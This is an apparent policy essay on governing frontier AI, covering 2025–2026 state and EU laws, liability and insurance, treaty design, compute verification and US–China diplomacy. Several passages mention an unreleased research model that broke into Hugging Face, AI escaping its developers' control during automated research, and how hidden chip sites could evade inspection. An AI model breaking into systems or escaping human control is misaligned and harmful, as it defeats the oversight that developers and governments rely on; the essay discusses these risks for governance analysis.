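The delay matters less for catastrophic risk because the rules on general-purpose models took effect as planned in August 2025, even though the companies had asked for a pause in those too. The rules require developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft. Europe also applies these duties to more models than the American states do, because its threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25 operations. CSIS found that in May 2026 Epoch AI's public estimates put only three models above the American threshold and about fifteen more above the European one.

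European legislators left much of the detail to a voluntary code of practice. The code calls for outside experts to evaluate models, but a developer can avoid this if its model is similar to one already judged safe, or if it cannot find suitable experts. Companies objected even to this version. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the group that drafted the code's technical safeguards, replied that developers should not "grade their own homework".

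### Are the laws enforced?

Four sets of rules for frontier developers are in force or about to be. The dates in the table come from KPMG and from Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), and the comparison of duties comes from CSIS.

| Rules | Start | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Outside evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | August 2025 | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Expected, with exceptions |
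| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days | Optional |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | Optional |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 2027 | 15 days | Yearly audit |

Nobody has reported a fine against a frontier developer under SB 53 in its first eleven months. New York cannot fine anyone under the RAISE Act until January. The Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026, a year after their duties began, and nobody has reported such a fine since. The absence of fines could mean that companies are obeying the law, that the law requires very little of them, or that nobody is checking. It is too early to tell which, but in California the law's limited requirements probably explain much of it.

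A fine deters a company only if the fine, multiplied by the chance of being caught, is more than the company saves by breaking the rule. If skipping a safety test saves $100 million by getting a model out sooner, and the chance of being caught is 50%, the fine would have to be more than $200 million. California's fine is at most $1 million per violation. New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in revenue. By this measure, only the European fine is large enough, and only if the Commission is willing to impose it on an American company.

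Companies have reasons to obey besides fines. A developer publicly found to have lied about safety could lose government contracts, and the finding could help anyone suing it. But companies can also see a small fine as a sign that the state doesn't take the rule very seriously.

Enforcement also requires staff. New York's new oversight office made its first full-time hire in September 2026, about three months before the law was due to take effect, according to Spangler (2026). Hochul said then that the state could also require safeguards such as a kill switch. The office opened its registration site on 10 November, and a week later the state's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a separate unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). New York's regulators have an advantage over California's because they can write detailed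 rules. California dropped a similar power for its attorney general and instead lets a state department recommend changes to the legislature, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) and the Assembly committee.

### Can Washington cancel the state laws?

Congress can override, or pre-empt, state laws, which would be more efficient for a company that dislikes them than fighting each one. In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to ban states from regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the budget bill.

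President Trump then tried to discourage state AI laws by executive order, without Congress. The December 2025 order set up a task force to challenge those laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal money from states with "onerous" ones. The order could not cancel any state law by itself, as Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That’s Legal* (2025) stressed. Six months later, states were passing more AI laws than before, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

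Later proposals to override state AI laws also included federal measures. Kelley (2026) explains in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* that a bipartisan House plan of June 2026 would have written existing federal AI programmes into law and overridden state laws for three years. The Senate draft of September went further on both federal rules and overriding state law. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that it would have given AI companies a legal duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws. Neither proposal had become law by mid-November, when New York was still preparing to enforce its own AI law.

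Federal pre-emption could improve safety, since a federal power to block dangerous models would do more than three state laws that mostly require companies to publish documents. The effect depends on whether Congress lets states exceed the federal standard. A weak standard that states could not exceed would be the worst result, because it would cancel the Illinois audits and prevent any state from trying something stronger.

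The three states have copied one another's frontier safety rules so closely that a developer could meet most of the requirements with one set of documents. This weakens companies' argument that a patchwork of state rules is expensive to follow, though that argument may hold for AI rules in general.

### What the laws have achieved

Three large states passed frontier AI laws despite a hostile federal government, well-funded opponents and a veto, which the strict sceptic has to explain. According to CSIS, part of the explanation is that the strictest bills failed, while those that resembled what leading companies were already doing became law. SB 53 fits this pattern. Wiener's office says in a press release on the California State Senate website that the bill turns the companies' voluntary commitments into law to create "a level playing field".

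Writing existing practice into law affects the companies that had not adopted the practice and makes it harder for the others to abandon it. Under SB 53, the state can fine a large developer for failing to follow its own published safety framework, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) points out. Previously, companies that broke such a promise faced only public disapproval.

SB 53 lets a company change its framework whenever it likes, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so the law would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause. It may also encourage companies to promise less, because a vague promise is harder to break.

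In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets the Californian and European rules. Its older Preparedness Framework, which includes practices that go beyond the law, remains a separate document. OpenAI may have wanted to give regulators a clear document, but the separation also keeps its more demanding promises out of that document. However, the new framework covers harmful manipulation, a risk included in the EU's code but not in the American state laws. European law therefore seems to have influenced what an American company assesses, or at least what it publicly says it assesses.

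These laws also have support beyond the usual advocates of regulation. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that generally favours free markets, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Ziosi and colleagues agree that SB 53 is a critical first step, and think its main purpose is to produce evidence for better laws later. They want California to build its capacity to evaluate models, make sure it hears about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research.

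Whether this plan works depends on what happens when the evidence arrives. The summer's break-ins were the kind of evidence the law was supposed to produce, but the public learned about them from companies and journalists. By the end of September, they had led to many bills and a voluntary White House accord, but no new federal law.

### Medicines and offshore oil

Other industries have faced the same pressures, with very different results.

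American drug companies cannot sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. The system owes much of its strength to thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. When a company applied to sell it in the United States in 1960, applications took effect automatically if the FDA didn't object soon enough. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, kept asking for better evidence of the drug's safety despite repeated pressure from the company, which withdrew its application in March 1962, after the birth defects had come to light. Later that year Congress required the FDA's active approval and made companies prove that their drugs worked. The necessary trials take years and can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Drug companies have lobbied for faster reviews for more than sixty years, but the basic requirement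 remains.

Offshore oil drilling shows how a regulator can fail. The Minerals Management Service was responsible for the safety of offshore rigs, but it also leased the seabed to oil companies and collected billions of dollars a year from them for the government. It had too few experts and relied heavily on standards written by the industry's own trade association. For years it wanted companies to adopt formal safety management systems, but the industry objected, and the systems stayed voluntary. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded, killing 11 workers and causing the largest marine oil spill in American history. The government made the systems compulsory that October and later split the agency to separate rig inspection from leasing.

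Three differences between the FDA and the oil regulator seem to have mattered most. First, a drug stayed off the market until the FDA acted, so delay hurt the company and gave it a reason to produce good evidence, whereas drilling usually continued if the oil regulator did nothing. Second, the FDA's main job was to protect patients, while the oil regulator also had to bring in money. Third, drug companies had to give the FDA detailed trial data, which its own scientists could check.

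A good structure makes capture by industry harder, but people still have to resist it, and even the FDA is not immune. In 1995 it approved the opioid OxyContin with a label that said its slow release was "believed to reduce" abuse, and the official who oversaw the review later went to work for the manufacturer. The drug contributed to an epidemic of addiction.

Current AI law is closer to the oil model. A developer can release a frontier model without anyone's approval, companies write their own safety frameworks, and the governments that regulate these companies also want tax revenue and technology from them. The Senate draft would have moved the law towards the drug model by letting the government block a release, but the release would still have gone ahead unless officials acted in time. Illinois's audits address the third difference by letting outsiders see the evidence.

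The system for approving drugs would not transfer easily to AI. A clinical trial measures something definite, such as how many patients recover, but there is no agreed test for whether an AI model could cause a catastrophe. A drug also stays the same after approval, but developers update their models every few months. An AI regulator would have to approve a company's methods and safeguards as well as each product, and it would need enough experts to do so without holding up harmless models for years.

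### Making carelessness expensive

Liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes but, unlike a rule, leaves it to find the cheapest way of avoiding that harm. Commercial pressure then pushes towards safety, at least for harms the company can afford to pay for.

People can already sue a careless AI developer for negligence, but they have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused their loss. Both are hard to prove when the company holds the evidence. Strict liability would make the developer pay even if it had been careful. The EU is moving in that direction. From 9 December 2026, its updated product liability rules treat software, including AI, as a product whose maker is strictly liable if a defect injures someone or damages their property. But the Commission abandoned a separate directive on AI liability in 2025.

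The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that after the controversy over SB 1047, state bills on frontier AI put more emphasis on transparency and less on liability. Liability arguably faces the same opposition as any other strict rule, but it has one political advantage because courts can apply negligence law without a new statute. To prevent this, the industry would have to persuade legislators to take an existing right away from victims, which is harder to defend in public than opposing a new bill.

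Insurance can make the incentive work before anyone is hurt. Suppose a law required each developer to carry $10 billion of cover. An insurer that thought a developer had a 5% chance of causing that much damage in a year would have to charge at least $500 million. If better security reduced the chance to 1%, the premium could fall to about $100 million, so the developer would save money if that security cost less than $400 million a year. The insurer would also want to inspect the company, and unlike a government, it would lose money if it were too lenient.

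Insurance would still not cover the largest disasters. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed a partial solution. When an AI causes a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse, courts would add punitive damages based on the disaster that might have happened. Developers would then have to account for catastrophic risk while they could still pay. Under this approach, a break-in like the one at Hugging Face could become very expensive, even though nobody was injured.

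Nuclear power suggests how to make companies care about their rivals' safety. Under a 1957 American law, the operator of each large reactor must buy as much private insurance as is available, now about $500 million. If an accident costs more than that, every operator must contribute up to roughly $160 million for each of its reactors, even if the accident happened at another company's plant. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the operators set up their own institute to inspect one another's plants.

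A similar pool could help with the least careful AI developer. In the earlier example, four developers are careful and one has a 20% chance of causing a disaster. If the five had to split a $10 billion bill equally, the careless one's risk would cost each of the others an average of $400 million. Halving that risk would save the careful four $800 million between them, which gives them a strong reason to share safety methods and demand inspections. However, the careless developer would pay only a fifth of the damage it caused, so it would also need to pay the first part of any claim alone, as nuclear operators do through their own insurance. A drawback of the nuclear law is that it limits the industry's total liability, so the public carries the risk beyond that limit.

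### The same pressure supports binding rules

Commercial pressure, which sceptics cite to show that laws will fail, is an even stronger reason not to rely on voluntary restraint. Suppose a precaution would cost a developer $1 billion, plus another $4 billion in lost customers if its rivals did not take it too. A developer that acts alone loses $5 billion. If a law makes everyone take the precaution, each loses only $1 billion, because no rival can win customers by skipping it. A company that could never justify taking the precaution alone might therefore be willing to accept the law.

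Some AI companies have themselves asked for regulation. When Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, it argued that pausing would let the least careful developers set the pace. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, has since asked for a law that would make the whole industry wait before using new models for AI research. Anthropic also endorsed California's SB 53, saying that powerful AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". In 2023 OpenAI called for governments to license powerful models.

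Statements like these are easy to make, and OpenAI's record shows why people distrust them. The company opposed SB 1047 in 2024 and SB 53 in 2025, each time because it preferred a federal law that did not exist. A company can sincerely want regulation in general and still oppose every actual bill. But Anthropic supported SB 53, which imposed duties on Anthropic as well as its rivals.

The argument for binding rules is incomplete, because a law has to pass before it can make every company pay, and companies can fight it together. In the example, five developers would together save $5 billion by defeating the law, so they could afford an enormous campaign. The public might gain far more from the law, but the benefit to each voter is small and uncertain, and few people will vote on this issue alone. Binding rules therefore have the best chance when the companies are divided, as they were over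 SB 53, or when an accident has made voters angry enough to outweigh the companies' spending, as thalidomide did in 1962.

Experts seem to think competitive pressure can be reduced. When Saeri and colleagues asked their panel to imagine that companies and governments took practical steps to reduce AI risks, the estimated chance of a catastrophe from racing fell from about 17% to 10% or less. The estimates for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks stayed above 10%. These are opinions about a hypothetical, and the steps were not limited to laws.

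A law can equalise costs only among the developers it covers. The California and New York laws exempt developers with less than $500 million in revenue from most duties, however capable their models are. The threshold protects start-ups from paperwork and probably made both laws easier to pass. It also lets a small company build on a powerful open-weight model without having to publish a safety framework.

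## What an international agreement would have to do

National laws also have little power over developers in other countries. Four of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index are headquartered outside the United States. An American state can stop them from selling to its residents, but it cannot inspect a training run in Hangzhou or Paris. Its residents can also download open-weight models from developers anywhere.

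A developer could also move its training to any country that has enough chips and electricity, or rent chips abroad without moving. A law on sales would not apply to a model that its owner never sells, such as the unreleased research model that broke into Hugging Face.

Fear of falling behind can stop governments from passing strict laws. Rendall and colleagues note that in 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI, and they quote President Trump's slogan, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A government that believes this will see any rule that slows its own developers as helping its rival.

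A pause by one country might not gain much time either. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. By December 2026, the best Chinese open-weight model was only about three months behind. If the United States and China both paused, the next country might need a couple of years to catch up.

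National laws are still useful. Most leading developers are American, so American law could cover much of the danger, and the EU's rules apply to anyone who sells a model there. A treaty would also need national laws to carry it out, because it binds governments rather than companies. The case for an agreement is that national laws will stay weak, or miss some dangerous developers, as long as each government has to worry about what the others are doing.

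### The parts of an agreement

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. Their draft agreement would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, and they accept that governments are not yet willing to sign it. But it includes every part that a milder agreement would need. Some of the principles in an earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), came from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

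The United States and China would lead because they have most of the frontier developers and enough influence to bring in other countries. They would form an executive council small enough to change the rules quickly as the technology advanced, and it could admit more members later. Eventually almost every country would have to join or accept the limits, since one holdout with enough chips could make everyone else's restraint ineffective.

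The main limits apply to training. Nobody could train a model with more than 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the American state laws. Members would have to approve and monitor any run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, and smaller runs would need no approval. The cap is strict enough to ban a run the size of the one that produced DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 operations. People could keep using existing models.

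A milder agreement could let training continue but require every frontier developer to meet the same safety standards. Countries would give up far less, but inspectors would have to judge whether a company's tests and safeguards were good enough, which is harder than counting operations.

The MIRI limits might continue even if researchers solved alignment. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might also want strong controls on misuse, and a plan to prevent a few people from gaining too much power, before they lifted the halt.

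A country that broke the rules or refused to join would face diplomatic pressure, then sanctions, and, as a last resort, attempts to disrupt its projects. Another proposed treaty, which *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reproduces in part, would require members to help with reasonable measures against projects in non-member countries, or at least not to obstruct them.

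In return, members would gain security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. For the United States and China, the main benefit would be confidence that the other was not racing. The bargain is uneven because the United States would give up its lead, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. Countries with no frontier developers might care more about access. *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), by three legal scholars, reviews the statements governments made at a UN meeting on AI in July 2026 and singles out access to the technology as a theme that could produce commitments.

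Supporters of a treaty also have to show that it is the best remedy. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component* criticises *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book that Scher and colleagues cite at the start of their proposal, for arguing for the danger much more fully than for a treaty as the way to avoid it. Scher and colleagues compare their plan with alternatives, such as a short pause or better defences. But their case for such a long halt depends mainly on their view that alignment is very hard, so someone who expected a solution soon could reasonably prefer a lighter agreement.

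### When cheating pays

An agreement is likely to last only if each member does better by keeping it than by breaking it. If a government would gain g by cheating, the penalty is f, and the others have a probability p of detecting it, then the expected penalty must exceed the gain:

pf > g, so p > g/f.

Suppose cheating is worth 10 and the penalty is 30. The chance of detection must be above 10/30, or one third, to deter cheating. A 20% chance makes the expected penalty 6, which is less than the gain from cheating, while a 50% chance raises it to 15, which is more.

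This calculation assumes that the cheat keeps the 10 even after the others find out. If they could also take away the gain, for instance by making the government delete an illegal model, any detection chance above 25% would be enough.

But governments do not always punish the violations they detect. Sanctions against the United States or China would also hurt the countries that imposed them. If there were only a 50% chance that other members would punish a violation they detected, the chance of detection would have to be above two thirds to deter it. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, leaves open how members should respond to a violation, which may matter as much as detecting it.

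Detection also takes time. Suppose inspectors have a 10% chance each year of finding a secret project. They would have a 19% chance of finding a two-year project before it finished and a 34% chance of finding a four-year one. With the same gain and penalty as before, only the two-year project would be worth the risk.

A penalty deters a government from cheating only if the other governments will still be able to impose it. If a secret project produced an AI that gave the cheating government a decisive military advantage, the others might not dare to punish it. In that case, making the penalty ten times larger would make no difference. The others would have to find the project and stop it before it finished. If the project needed twelve months, and they took eight to find it and six more to act, they would be two months too late.

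The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) schedules its inspections by how long a state would need to turn its nuclear material into a bomb. The less time the material would take to convert, the more often the agency checks it.

MIRI's draft would leave AI chips in use under monitoring, so a country that openly quit the agreement could start an illegal training run soon afterwards. If members had instead dismantled the chips and the industry that makes them, Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose to keep the chips because current AI is useful, and they hope close monitoring and a determined response would be enough.

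Solving alignment could make members more tempted to cheat on an agreement, just as it could embolden someone planning a coup, because they could rely on their AI to obey them. The agreement may therefore be harder to keep, although obedient AI might also help members monitor one another.

### What inspectors can check

Frontier AI is easier to monitor than most software, because training it takes thousands of specialised chips that only a few companies can make. Under MIRI's draft, members would find the existing chips, track new ones from the factory, and allow large groups of chips only in monitored buildings. A group would count as large if it had more computing power than 16 H100s. (The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.)

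A very large data centre is hard to hide. Satellites can photograph it, infrared images can show its heat, and news reports and social media posts may mention its construction. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that inspectors could then visit suspicious sites. They could also compare declared data centres with their plans to check for hidden rooms, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants.

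A trusted server can also check roughly where a chip is by sending it a message and timing the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres from the server. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) includes this method among several that could help enforce export rules now and international agreements later, although these methods can only reveal violations, not stop them.

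Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. Training a model and running one produce different patterns of power use and network traffic, but an operator could fake these patterns. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes giving inspectors temporary access to a data centre's code so they can record what its permitted work looks like and later watch for anything different. MIRI's draft would first give inspectors continuing physical access to the chips, then rely more on tamper-resistant monitoring inside the chips once engineers had developed it. Governments and companies would worry that inspectors might steal their secrets.

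No instrument can measure how dangerous a model is. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts this with a 1987 treaty that banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Inspectors of AI would have to count chips and operations, which are only a rough guide to what a model can do.

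They would also need to find much smaller sites than researchers have shown they can detect. *How to Catch a GPU* cites evidence that outsiders could detect a site with the computing power of about 10,000 H100s. This figure comes from one analysis, and smaller sites may also be detectable. The table shows roughly how long sites of different sizes would take to reach MIRI's two thresholds and the American one, if each chip performed 10^15 useful operations a second.

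| Number of chips | 10^22 operations | 10^24 operations | 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 week | 2 years | 200 years |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | 3 years |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 4 months |

A hidden site with 1,000 chips could exceed MIRI's upper limit in less than two weeks. Members would probably have to rely on sales records, intelligence services and whistleblowers to find it. The higher American threshold would be much easier to police, because a site would need about 10,000 chips to reach it within a few months.

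The survey also gives little attention to governments that hide their sites. It assumes that each country enforces the rules at home, without explaining how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Those checks are probably the hardest part, since each country would suspect the other of hiding chips. Inspectors could test some of these methods now at data centres whose owners volunteer, but no international body has the authority to demand entry.

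### How cheaper training and open models weaken the limits

A fixed limit on computation becomes weaker as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite research which found that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by about two thirds each year. If that continued, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and its developer would no longer need approval. Members could keep lowering the thresholds, but they would have to monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips, and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this and think it would be wrong to try.

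For this reason, their draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable. One idea can equal years of ordinary progress. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, few enough for governments to monitor through interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers.

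A research ban would still be the weakest part of the agreement. New ideas are much easier to hide than data centres, and AI may let a small secret team do the work of a large one. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that even studying how to enforce a ban carries some risk, because the results could help people evade it.

Limits on training also do nothing about models that people have already downloaded. Sixteen unmonitored chips are enough to run many of these models or to remove their safeguards. A developer could also improve a downloaded model, for example by distillation, with far less computation than training a new one would take.

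Scher and colleagues accept that if someone had already trained a model capable of causing a catastrophe, governments would have to control the use of AI as well as its training, which would be more invasive. They wrote this in November 2025, before the break-ins of 2026. An agreement starting now would also need to stop developers from releasing the weights of more dangerous models.

### Three earlier treaties

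Governments have tried to restrain dangerous technologies before. Their success has depended largely on how easily they could detect violations and how much money was at stake.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, lets five countries keep nuclear weapons for the time being. Its other members agree not to build them and to let the IAEA inspect their nuclear material, and in return they get access to civilian nuclear technology. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, but only nine have it today. The treaty is one reason, along with military alliances and the difficulty of making bomb material. The treaty has also had serious failures. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors were visiting its declared sites, and they discovered how large it was only after the 1991 Gulf War. North Korea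 announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly employed tens of thousands of people in the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992. Inspection is difficult because a laboratory can use much of the same equipment to make vaccines or weapons. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan for inspections, arguing that they would miss cheats and could expose the secrets of its drug companies.

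The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and every country in the world has joined. Members restricted trade in these chemicals with countries that stayed out, and richer members paid poorer ones to switch to alternatives. DuPont, the largest manufacturer, came to support international limits once it expected to sell substitutes. Anyone with the right instruments can detect violations in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell sharply after the authorities there took action.

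| | How easily outsiders can detect cheating | Commercial cost of compliance | Known cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Fairly easily at declared sites, less so at secret ones | Low, since members can still use nuclear power | Iraq, North Korea |
| Biological Weapons Convention | With great difficulty | Low, though inspections could expose trade secrets | Soviet Union |
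| Montreal Protocol | Easily, though finding the source can take years | High at first, then lower as substitutes appeared | Illegal CFC-11 production in China |
| AI agreement like MIRI's | Fairly easily at large data centres, with difficulty for small sites and research | Very high | None yet, because there is no agreement |

Large training runs are most like the nuclear case, because they need rare equipment and large sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares a register of chips to the IAEA's accounts of nuclear material. Research and small models are more like biology, because the same people and equipment can serve both permitted and forbidden purposes.

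An AI agreement would cost companies much more than any of these treaties did. No company had become worth a trillion dollars by selling nuclear or biological weapons, and CFCs were a small part of the chemical industry. The ozone treaty suggests that companies can go from opposing a ban to supporting it when they have a good substitute. If researchers found a way to build aligned AI that was as cheap and capable as less reliable systems, developers would lose little by accepting a ban on those systems. But this would not help prevent people from misusing AI.

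### Diplomacy in late 2026

As a first step, China and the United States agreed during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, broadly matches the White House's account. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it is unclear how serious an incident would have to be for them to use the channel, or what each side would tell the other. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts thought the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating.

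Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Xi wanted AI to remain under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation. But the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the next day that both leaders wanted humans always to be involved in military decisions that use AI. He said competition would not affect this promise, but also that American developers had to keep their lead, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. That week, the United States also moved to tighten China's access to advanced chips. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

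The right two countries are therefore talking, but they have announced no limits on what developers may build and no way of checking the military promise. Outsiders would find it very hard to tell whether a person or an AI had chosen a target. Still, arms control has started modestly before. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their crisis hotline in 1963 and signed their first treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons nine years later. MIRI's draft also proposes to begin with transparency and trust-building and add limits in stages. However, at the current pace of AI, nine years would be a very long time to wait for limits.

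The United Nations has involved far more countries. Its scientific panel on AI published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a co-chair of the panel, said science could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). A week later, more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 countries attended the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. The review in EJIL: Talk! found that governments had offered very little on how to stop AI from becoming a threat to peace or security.

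Universal membership gives the UN process its legitimacy but makes substantial agreement harder, as the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) explains. The next Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027. Its chairs, from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, must try to get governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities before a wider UN review that September, according to the Center's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). Even if they succeed, governments will still be far from agreeing to a binding limit.

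The United States has also stayed out of some of the shared scientific work. Bengio and colleagues list China, but not the United States, among the countries that nominated expert advisers for the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*. Countries would find it hard to negotiate an agreement without a common view of the risks, though that view alone would not be enough.

### Could the authority become oppressive?

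An authority strong enough to stop secret AI projects might also be strong enough to abuse its power. MIRI's draft would have governments track chips, monitor training and question researchers. A government could use the same powers against its critics and claim that the treaty required it. The draft's executive council would start with only two members, one of them a one-party state. If those two used the agreement to keep the best AI for themselves, other countries could do little to stop them.

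Scher and colleagues take this objection seriously but think it applies even more strongly to a world without an agreement. Without one, they expect that perhaps one to ten people would control an aligned superintelligence, with little public oversight. They also point out that the US government already carries out extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear sites and restricts the publication of nuclear research. To prevent abuse, they suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries.

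This reply is strong if superintelligence is close and would otherwise belong to a handful of people. It is weaker if national laws could prevent that concentration, or if superintelligence is decades away, because the monitoring would start now. Pointing out that governments already have similar powers will not reassure anyone who thinks governments abuse them.

The danger from the authority would depend mostly on what it controls. The IAEA has no weapons, works with the consent of its members, and cannot enforce the rules by itself. An AI inspectorate could have similar limits. It would own no powerful AI, and it would report violations but leave the response to member governments. That would be much safer than an international project that controlled the world's only superintelligence, because the project's leaders could become the kind of rulers the agreement was meant to prevent.

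An inspectorate weakened by these limits may act too late. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* discusses an even looser model, the Financial Action Task Force, whose members agree on common standards against money laundering and review one another's compliance without a formal treaty. A similar body for AI would spread power widely and might work well for shared safety standards, but it might also act too late and could hardly stop a secret project that needed only a few months.

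The risk of oppression also grows as training becomes cheaper, because monitoring might have to extend from large data centres, where it would hardly affect most people, to powerful home computers, where it would affect almost everyone. Members could agree in advance that inspectors may not examine computers below a certain size, and let the agreement expire unless their legislatures renewed it every few years. But if dangerous AI eventually needed less computing power than that limit, governments would have to either expand surveillance or accept more danger.

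## Whether one leader or a coalition could keep the rest safe

Governments may sign such an agreement too late, or never. Some people therefore propose that whoever has the best AI, or controls the chips it runs on, should keep everyone else from causing a disaster, without waiting for the whole world to consent.

### A careful leader

In the mildest version, a careful developer stays ahead and uses its lead to make its AI safe. If it finds a problem, it can stop to fix it before anyone overtakes. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, a leader with a large enough lead takes every precaution.

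A developer can use its lead to do safety work, but doing so shrinks the lead. If a company is six months ahead and each new model needs two months of safety work that its rivals skip, the lead is gone after three models. Nobody knows how long a lead would be enough, because nobody knows how much work it would take to make a very capable AI safe.

Current leads are short. The top American companies are within a few months of one another. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report on a study by a Washington think tank, puts the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind American ones. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives a possible gap of up to nine months. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro is closer, at 93 days behind. Amodei has suggested waits of up to 90 days, and if the longest set American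 developers back by that full amount, it would use up nearly all of their lead over Kimi.

A short lead could become more valuable if AI took over AI research. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at about 100 times human speed. Even if progress became only ten times faster overall, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old pace, but the people checking the AI would still have only six months. Hendrycks and colleagues add that nobody can rehearse the later stages without risking a disaster, and they think a developer who ran the process at full speed with existing safeguards would probably lose control.

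The slowdown that Amodei called for in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) is hard to combine with staying ahead. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* explains that if automated AI research is dangerous enough to justify speed limits, the United States can risk slowing down only if China does too.

Trying to get ahead can also speed up the race. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence would alarm China into hostile countermeasures. They also expect that officials who feared losing might accept a chance of 10% or more that their own AI would escape control, whereas they note that the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of the first atomic test igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. In Stafford and colleagues' model, the most dangerous competitor is a hostile state that is behind but could still win. A lead of a few months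 may therefore be particularly bad, because it is too short to make the follower give up or to allow much safety work.

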